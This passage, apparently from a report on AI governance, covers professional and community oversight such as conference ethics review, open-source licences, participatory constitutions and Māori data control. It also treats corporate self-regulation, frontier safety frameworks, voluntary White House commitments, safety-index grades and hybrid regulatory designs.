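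Dieselgate partly supports the objection. In 2017, an American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had worked on the emissions software, to 40 months in prison. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, the following year, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Most of the evidence about AI companies, including Orr and Davis's interviews, also suggests power lies above the individual engineer.

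The objection is strong against codes and licences that stand alone, because they oblige an employee to refuse harmful work but do nothing to the employer who asks for it. It has less force against whistleblower protection, which gives employees a right they are free not to use. Its force against named duties depends on who is named. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to make a specific senior manager answerable for each important area of the business, which puts personal responsibility near the top.

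A fair duty on an employee would be small enough for them to carry out, and would come with a matching duty on the employer. The data scientist who selects the hiring files would have to record whom they leave out. The provider would have to allow time for this and could not release the tool without the record. If the record were missing because a manager had cancelled the work, the manager and the company would be responsible. A data scientist who knowingly falsified the record would still be to blame, because junior employees make some choices of their own, and a system that excused all of them would give engineers no reason to object.

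## Reaching professional and affected communities

A code of ethics or a licence applies to engineers individually, while a professional community can set expectations for thousands of people who share neither an employer nor a government. A research conference applies the same rules to researchers from Google, Tsinghua University and a two-person start-up, and its reviewers can follow technical work that most inspectors could not. A conference may therefore govern work that a company sees only in part and a state struggles to understand.

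Affected communities have a different claim. Rejected applicants know what the hiring tool did to them, and neither the provider nor a ministry can consent on their behalf. But what they know seldom reaches the people who build such systems. Ganesh (2024) argues in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem* that "responsible AI" has mostly meant design changes that some companies made after a handful of successful campaigns, with no consistent route for other complaints.

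The power of professional and affected communities depends largely on whether they control something developers need, such as places at a conference, recordings of a language or land.

### Impact statements and ethics review

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading venue for machine-learning research, began requiring every paper to include a section on "broader impact" that discussed possible harms as well as benefits. Careers in the field depend heavily on conference papers, so the organisers had considerable power over authors. They used little of it, since their rules did not allow a paper to be rejected for a poor statement alone.

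For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers, which averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of papers in effect opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable", which the organisers allowed for theoretical work. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. On average, statements contained 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", though counting words is a crude way to measure candour. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a separate survey in which most authors had spent less than two hours on the task.

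*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 such statements. Efficiency came up most often, in 90 statements, and authors did not always explain who would benefit from it. Bias appeared in 72, privacy in 58 and effects on work in 19. Some authors declared that their research had no negative effects.

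NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. Under its instructions, which *FormCoach* (2025) reproduces, the organisers will reject any paper without the checklist, but answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined a similar form at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, and found that authors complied less with questions about ethics and social impact than with those about reproducibility, and that most dismissed the risks of their work.

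Ethics review has had more force. In 2020, the NeurIPS organisers sent ethics advisers 13 papers that reviewers had flagged and that had strong technical reviews. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset. Computer security conferences have gone further. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, list the 2026 rules of six such conferences, all of which can reject a paper that breaks their ethics requirements.

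But a rejected paper can still appear elsewhere. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes all its submissions and reviews, so *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) could track flagged papers after rejection or withdrawal. It found later public versions of 446. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76 (17 per cent) had relevant changes to methods or procedures, such as removing identifying details from data.

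Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then abandoned those concessions after rejection. Scholz's enforcement game would predict this, because a new panel at the next conference does not know about the previous round. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before data collection ends.

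Their figures may understate the effect of review, since they exclude projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. Some flags may also have been mistaken, since usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the concern. Companies also don't have to submit their work for review, which is a larger gap. OpenAI submitted its GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS but self-published its GPT-4 technical report in 2023.

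### Open-source norms and licences

Open-source developers publish their code so that anyone can use, study and change it. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 11 members of a project that makes software for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The project's leaders oppose using the software for pornography without the subject's consent, which made up 96 per cent of online deepfakes in a 2019 study. They ban anyone who even discusses explicit content on their chat server, which cuts that person off from technical help and company but not from the software.

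The project's leaders believed they could do little more. They had adopted a licence that protects "Freedom 0", the principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. They had considered a filter to block nude images, but any programmer could delete it and publish a copy of the project, known as a fork. One leader expected users to move to the fork, where nobody would enforce ethical rules, and described adding such limits as "shooting yourself in the foot".

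The community partly set this limit for itself. Its leaders chose the licence, and a filter that a programmer can remove may still stop someone who cannot program. Widder and colleagues also point out that openness works well against a different kind of harm. Someone had hidden a cryptocurrency-mining program inside a closed deepfake app. Outsiders are more likely to catch that sort of thing when they can read the code, though publishing it gives the makers no control over how people use the software.

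Some AI developers have abandoned Freedom 0 and release models under licences that forbid certain uses, such as spreading disinformation. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for the principle, opposes such terms, even one that forbids torture. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) explains that the foundation considers them unenforceable. There are also so many possible ethical conditions that obeying all of them would be practically impossible.

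Evidence on enforcement so far favours the foundation. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 models with a licence, 12.1 per cent had terms restricting how people could use them, and 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source terms. They support the restrictions but describe tools for tracking whether users obey them as "severely lacking". A developer might sue a company that openly advertises a forbidden use, but would probably never learn what an anonymous user does on a home computer.

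Wikipedia's volunteers are in a stronger position because a bot that edits the encyclopedia has to work on their site. Arslan's *Beyond frameworks* describes how the bot's operator must apply in public and complete a monitored trial. The community can later withdraw its permission.

### arXiv's cap on submissions

The preprint server arXiv also controls access to something researchers want, a place to post papers before peer review. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October each person could submit only two papers a month, as a "stopgap" while arXiv worked out what to expect of authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's,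 according to 404 Media reporter Gault (2026).

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, 4.4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The average monthly increase over the previous two years was about 2.8 per cent, so growth shows no sign of slowing.

However, one month is weak evidence, and the total is a poor test of a rule meant to share out the moderators' time. If most authors post no more than two papers a month, the cap doesn't affect them, and the total can keep growing as more people submit. A better test would be whether the most prolific submitters sent fewer papers and everyone else's appeared sooner.

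Authors who work in groups can also easily avoid the cap, because it applies only to the person who uploads a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. arXiv imposes a harsher penalty, a one-year suspension, on authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper. But it requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist (CERN Courier, 2026), so an author can avoid suspension for a worthless paper by checking its references.

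Both rules protect a resource that arXiv's users share, much as Ostrom's fishing communities protected their fish, and neither concerns whether research could hurt anyone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, extends Ostrom's theory to datasets and models, on the grounds that copying them doesn't use them up but the labour of maintaining them is scarce. One of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. At best, these professional communities let authors and moderators take part, but not a woman whose face appears in a deepfake, because she isn't a member.

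### From consultation to veto

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein arranged citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, with manipulation at the bottom, consultation in the middle and citizen control at the top. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Fernando Delgado and colleagues, 2023) sets out a similar scale for AI, which runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them and finally letting them own the project. The table applies these four forms to the hiring tool and adds a veto, which lets people stop a project but not direct it.

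| Form | What a jobseekers' group could do | What the provider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Comment on the plan | Ignore the comments |
| Inclusion | Help design one part, such as the test for bias | Decide everything else |
| Collaboration | Share decisions about the target and the data | Abandon the project if they disagree |
| Ownership | Set the tool's purpose and decide who may use it | Work for the group as a contractor |
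| Veto | Block the release | Redesign the tool or sell it elsewhere |

Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. Most projects did little more than consult people. Designers asked them for preferences or reactions to a system whose purpose was already fixed, and seldom let them decide what to build or whether to build it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

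Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write one. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

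Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and here it found two. The researchers preferred statements that both groups accepted, so they scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one with 95 and 40 per cent scores 0.38. This prevents a large group from outvoting a small one.

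About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics and had similar political leanings. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and on contentious topics it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing.

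These were research models. The clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models. Participants had some influence, but Anthropic set the question, helped to edit the answers and decided what to keep. Taiwan's government has used the same voting software in a process called vTaiwan, and Arslan reports that the results informed legislation in several cases. In both countries, participants' power depends on what the company or government does with the results.

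### Indigenous control of data

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had contributed roughly 300 hours of labelled speech, which Te Hiku used to build its own speech-recognition system. It turned down outside companies that wanted the data. Its licence treats the broadcaster as a guardian of the recordings and requires that their use benefit Māori.

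Te Hiku's approach fits a wider movement. Under the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), a people should govern data about itself. Ordinary data protection law mostly gives rights to individuals, but one speaker's consent is not enough to decide what happens to a language. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, argues that Māori should govern all Māori data. In Africa, the Masakhane community builds datasets and models for languages that large companies have neglected.

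Te Hiku is close to the ownership end of the range. It chose the problem, collected the data and decides who may use the result. Its licence resembles the restrictive ones on Hugging Face, but Te Hiku can also refuse to hand over the recordings, so it does not have to detect every breach. This control covers only its own archive. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on audio from the internet that included more than 1,300 hours in Māori. Te Hiku objected publicly but could not remove Māori from the training data.

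### Local decisions on data centres

Residents near a proposed data centre often come closest to having a veto, because developers need land, water and permission to build. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used city water. In January 2026 Madison, Wisconsin, paused new data centres for a year. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion in American projects blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025, though the delayed projects may still go ahead.

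The veto is weaker than these votes suggest. Project Blue's developer went ahead with the project outside the city limits, using a cooling system that needed much less water. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. The developer and the landowners sued, and the township settled within weeks in return for payments for local needs. OpenAI and Oracle later announced the site as part of Stargate, their programme of giant data centres.

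A local council can therefore get a project moved or improved, and sometimes stop it. But under planning law it considers matters such as noise, traffic and water, and it has no say over which models a company trains in a data centre it approves. Refusing a data centre may only send it to a poorer town that needs the tax revenue.

### Unpaid, unrepresentative and divided participants

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), the sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues argue that much participation in AI is unrecognised work. Anyone who has picked out traffic lights to prove they are human may have labelled images for a company without pay or any say in how they are used. Invited participants can be in much the same position when they spend an evening explaining their experience to a developer, who gains a better product and a good reputation. If the developer had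 already made the decisions, the event is only for show.

Participants may also be the wrong people. Sloane has raised this concern about the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the European Commission opened in 2018 to gather views on AI policy. Anyone could join, but taking part required time and an interest in EU policy, which lobbyists and academics are more likely to have than people whom a hiring tool has rejected. Anthropic's sample of Americans avoided some of this self-selection, but it left out Claude users in other countries. A sample that mirrors the population also contains few members of any small group that a model treats badly.

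Even when the right people are consulted, they will disagree. In Saline Township, the landowners who wanted to sell were as local as the neighbours who objected. Among applicants rejected by the hiring tool, women with career breaks and men over fifty might each want a correction that leaves fewer interviews for the other. Voting rules handle such conflicts in different ways, each with a drawback. For example, the score that rewarded agreement between Polis's two groups multiplied the share of each group that agreed, so a need recognised by only a tenth of each group would score just 0.01.

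Payment is the easiest reply to the first complaint. It compensates people for their time and lets poorer people attend, but paid advisers can still be powerless unless their decisions are binding. In Barcelona, members of the health-data cooperative Salus.Coop share their records with researchers through an organisation they control, so they can withhold the data if they dislike the terms. When votes are binding, it matters more who counts as a member and who speaks for the members. Tripartism partly addresses this by letting rival groups challenge a representative who betrays the members' interests.

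Sasha Costanza-Chock's 2020 book *Design Justice* describes a movement of that name whose central demand is that the people a design affects most lead the work from the start, when they can still change its purpose. The Collingridge dilemma applies to these people as much as to regulators. A jobseekers' group that approves the hiring tool at the planning stage cannot know that recruiters will stop reading after the twentieth name. Early approval would protect its members better if the group could reopen the decision once the tool was in use.

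### The stages that communities reach

Professional communities act mainly at evaluation and release. Researchers submit a paper to a conference after they have chosen the problem and collected the data, and they post it to arXiv later still. Open-source projects can shape the design of their own software, but they have little control over its use outside their channels.

Affected communities can influence the data stage when they hold the data, as Te Hiku does, and the training stage when a company invites them or needs their land. They rarely influence which problem someone else's project tries to solve. Once a system is in use, they can complain, campaign or go to court. In Buenos Aires, a judge suspended the city's live facial-recognition system and later ruled its operation unconstitutional. In São Paulo, courts ordered the metro operator to stop using similar technology in advertising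 screens. Arslan counts both cases as governance from outside the formal frameworks, but each depended on a court that could order the operator to stop.

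## Reaching companies and industry bodies

A company can withdraw a product in an afternoon, without waiting for a judge as campaigners in Buenos Aires and São Paulo had to. It also decides what to build, which data to buy and when to release, so it has some control over every stage of development. The fourth premise in the case for multi-scalar governance is that companies have this control, but private governance alone lacks force (the power to stop a company from doing something profitable) and legitimacy (a mandate from the people its decisions affect).

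### From an outside demand to a decision

Suppose a new law forbids unjustified differences between groups in hiring. The provider of the hiring tool must turn that phrase into instructions its staff can follow. Its lawyers write a policy requiring the product team to explain why any group's pass rate falls below four-fifths of the highest group's, a threshold from American employment guidelines. The company also sets up a release gate, a checkpoint that no product can pass until the team has supplied certain evidence. The tool's impact ratio of 0.60 is below the threshold, so the case goes to a review board, which may approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions. A year later, internal auditors, who report to the directors and not to the product managers, check a sample of past releases to see whether anyone skipped the gate.

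Something can go wrong at each handover. The lawyers may reduce the law to whatever is easy to measure, and a senior manager may have the right to waive the gate. Internal auditors mostly compare what staff did with what the policy requires, so if the policy never mentions labels, they will probably miss the biased label.

Review boards often only advise. In 2022 most members of an AI ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, voted against even a small police trial of Taser-armed drones. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members publicly resigned, which achieved more than their vote had, and Axon paused the project. Even a board with full legal authority may struggle to use it. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and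 Altman was back within five days.

### Standards, certificates and industry associations

Industry bodies spread such procedures from one company to another. In December 2023 the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. To be certified, a company must define which parts of its business the system covers, assess how its AI could affect people, assign responsibilities, monitor the results and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and information for users, and the company may leave out any of them if it explains why. An outside certification body inspects the company's records and interviews its staff. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body normally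 returns each year during that time. Certified companies include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

The certificate covers how a company is run, so it does not guarantee a good product. The provider could get one while selling a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.60, as long as it had recorded the gap, assessed it under its own criteria and put someone in charge of it. For the supermarket, the certificate mainly makes it more likely that a record of the gap exists.

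Other standards apply to products directly. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains a format for attaching a signed record of origin to an image or recording. The format is useful only if many companies adopt it, so each has a commercial reason to cooperate. European Union law also gives some standards a legal role. Companies also form associations to share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to publish guidance on the most capable models and exchange what they learn about risks.

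More organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but progress is uneven and has not kept pace with the spread of AI.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The developers of the most capable models have also written rules for themselves. A frontier safety framework lists abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests its models against the thresholds and promises specific safeguards once a model crosses one. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

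By mid-2026 Meta and xAI had frameworks too, and most of the frameworks had grown longer. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

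It is also often unclear who can stop a release. The index recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the thresholds were not binding.

Companies have a serious argument for retreating from unilateral pauses. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, one of which may soon release an equally dangerous model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said much the same. All of them made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could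 verify. None defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it could end. If the argument is right, no single company's framework can provide the restraint that matters most, and the companies have in effect accepted part of the fourth premise.

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can act alone. Within days of the public release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive. Whether or not the order was wise, no advisory board has the power to impose one like it.

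### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could and could not do, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

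Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the signatories had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications for evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

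The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies were readiest to keep promises that suited them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also good advertising. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 per cent for this, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Even if the other five had each met two of the three indicators, the average would be 20.8.)

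A company that scored zero may have kept its promise without publishing evidence. The companies did not agree to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting, and there are good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. Other scores are generous. Most companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents abuse material from being detected.

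The study measures whether companies' conduct matched their promises. It cannot show whether the promises changed that conduct, because it has no comparison with what the companies would have done anyway. The same caution applies to the scores of the Frontier Model Forum's six members at the time, which averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Membership may help, but the members also include some of the largest companies in the industry.

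Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role, and allow the public to check them. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a second White House agreement, a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the agreement as a continuation of self-regulation.

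The agreement had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. These terms are more precise than the 2023 text, but they set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the auditing requirement of the first deadline by signing a contract.

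### The grades in 2026

The AI Safety Index rates the quality of companies' safety practices, whereas Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept particular promises. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, against fixed standards and not against one another. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get an overall grade. The table gives the overall grade and the grades for three of the six domains.

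| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

OpenAI could score 83 per cent in one exercise and a C in the other because a company can keep modest promises and still be poorly prepared. All nine companies had their lowest or joint-lowest score in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that might match or exceed human abilities.

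Low grades partly reflect non-response to the institute's survey. Five companies answered it, and the four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves, and reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators credit a company for answering the survey and for endorsing a statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence. A careful company could reasonably refuse to endorse that statement. The evidence predates the break-ins of July 2026, so the grades for Anthropic and OpenAI do not account for them.

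### What companies can do better than governments

Defenders of self-regulation can accept mediocre grades and still argue that a government would do worse, because companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. Their engineers see a model's logs, failed tests and behaviour before release, while an inspector may not know that the model exists.

Companies also act faster than governments. Anthropic's first safety framework came two years before California's law requiring such documents. Albergotti (2026) argues in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that AI laws go out of date almost as soon as they pass. A company's decision to hold back a model or fix a fault can also take effect in every country where it operates, without a treaty.

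The American nuclear industry shows how well an industry body can regulate its members. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect member plants and grades the results. Chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributed its strength to a shared fear that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry. AI companies may come to share that fear, but they compete for the same customers, whereas the electricity companies of 1979 mostly had local monopolies and lost little by helping one another. Rees also found that the institute relied on the federal nuclear regulator, which could close a plant that ignored the institute.

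The chemical industry's experience was less encouraging. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, its American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and made participation a condition of membership. For years the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Companies with poor records could benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much.

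The two cases support a limited version of the premise about force. Private bodies can change what companies do when their members watch one another closely and a state backs them. A published promise with neither is much weaker, and a company can withdraw it as quickly as it made it.

Even a competent company faces a problem of legitimacy, because when it decides how much risk of a cyberattack is acceptable, it decides for people who never bought its product. Negotiating with a government does not necessarily solve this. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about rules that officials and the largest developers were keeping from public view. An industry rulebook can also favour the companies that helped to write it.

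### Ethics washing

Critics call ethical commitments "ethics washing" when their main effect is to improve a company's reputation or delay regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about a European Commission expert group he belonged to. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote that after industry representatives objected, the group presented these in its final guidelines only as "critical concerns".

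The charge is hard to prove because it concerns motives. A more practical test is whether a company has ever accepted a loss to keep a commitment. Anthropic passed this test in 2026 when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and then lost a Pentagon contract. Meta did less well. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found its written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

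### When companies define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for a process in which the organisations that a law governs help to decide what the law means. This can happen without any cynicism. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination at work but did not spell out what an employer had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, grievance procedures and diversity offices. These became normal in large companies, and judges began to treat having them as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, so the companies' idea of compliance became part of the law.

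Edelman and four colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to such structures more often over time. They were most likely to do so when the person suing had little power and when the case depended on something the court could not observe directly.

Both conditions would hold for an applicant who sued over the hiring tool. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. A company that found and corrected a breach could defend itself by showing that it followed ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. A judge who cannot examine the model might accept the certificate as proof of care.

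Companies invented safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish and follow one. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to "industry-consensus best practices". A developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. If the leading companies all weaken the same promise, the weaker version may become the consensus.

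Borrowing procedures from companies can be reasonable, since they may have found the most workable method. The danger Edelman identified is that courts and regulators check that the procedure exists and stop asking what it achieves. The evidence comes from American employment cases before 2000, so it is not yet clear how far courts will defer to AI companies.

### Management-based regulation

Management-based regulation is one way to use companies' knowledge without leaving everything to them. Each company must study the risks of its own business, write a plan to control them and follow it, or face a penalty. This is closely related to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) distinguishes management-based regulation from prescriptive rules, which specify the method, and performance-based rules, which specify the result.

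Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained in 2003 that management-based regulation suits cases where a regulator can neither prescribe a method nor set a target. It can prescribe a method if companies are much alike and it knows what works, and it can set a target if it can measure the result. A regulator can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, so a target is at least possible there, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a new model will help someone shut down a power grid.

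Coglianese and Colton Crum apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed barriers to work. They prefer a "leash", which leaves room for exploration but protects others only while someone maintains oversight. The hiring tool's provider would have to identify how the tool could discriminate, decide how to test for that, keep records and repeat the process after each major change.

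Recent American laws on the most capable models largely follow this design. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act is similar in spirit. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says that regulators there want companies to show that they have considered the risks, and mostly leave the method to them.

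Some evidence suggests that such laws work. Lori Bennear (2007) compared about 31,000 American factories in the 1990s, when 14 states required manufacturers to plan how they would prevent pollution. Factories in those states reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere did. But manufacturers already had to report their releases to the government, so any failure to cut them was visible. They could also save money by wasting fewer chemicals, whereas an AI company may gain nothing from delaying a launch.

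The main weakness is that planning can become mere paperwork. A company may write a thorough plan that its engineers never read, or one so vague that the company can hardly break it. A regulator without the expertise to recognise a bad plan, or the authority to reject it, will only check that the document exists, like the judges Edelman studied.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a different hybrid in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They first argue that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements (the technical deficit). They add that leaving those requirements to industry creates a democratic deficit, because the requirements involve value choices that accountable public bodies ought to make.

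Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants as a measurement or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable effect on one group. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. Companies must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, which writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises breaches. The government audits the private regulators and sets rules to keep them honest and competing.

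For the hiring tool, one private regulator might automatically sample rankings every week, and another might send statisticians to examine the labels. The one that got the required result at lower cost would have a competitive advantage. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in monitoring technology that governments are unlikely to build. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

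Private regulation depends heavily on how well the government can measure outcomes. If the government requires only that women and men pass at equal rates, the cheaper private regulator could have every client adjust its cut-offs without correcting the biased ranking. The regulator that examined the labels would charge more and do no better on the official measure.

Outcomes are even harder to judge when disasters are rare. Suppose the government wants each company's yearly chance of a catastrophic incident to be below 1 per cent. If the true chance is exactly 1 per cent, the probability of seeing no incident in *n* company-years is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. Six companies would therefore need about 50 years without an incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that they met the target. The government would have to judge private regulators by their tests and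 procedures instead, which brings back the problem of paperwork.

Companies also choose and pay their regulator, just as issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent private regulators from competing for customers by being lenient. The government must therefore be willing to revoke a licence, which is difficult if every AI company depends on one of only two or three private regulators. Clark's employer would be one of the regulators' customers. Hadfield and Clark do not expect the model to work everywhere and present it as an addition to other forms of regulation.

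No law appears to have adopted the whole design by December 2026, though several contain parts of it.

| Law or proposal | Must companies use a private body? | What the private body does | How the state controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's model | Yes | Sets detailed requirements and enforces them | Licence that depends on outcomes |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Yes, large developers, every year | Audits compliance with the act | Rules on independence and experience |
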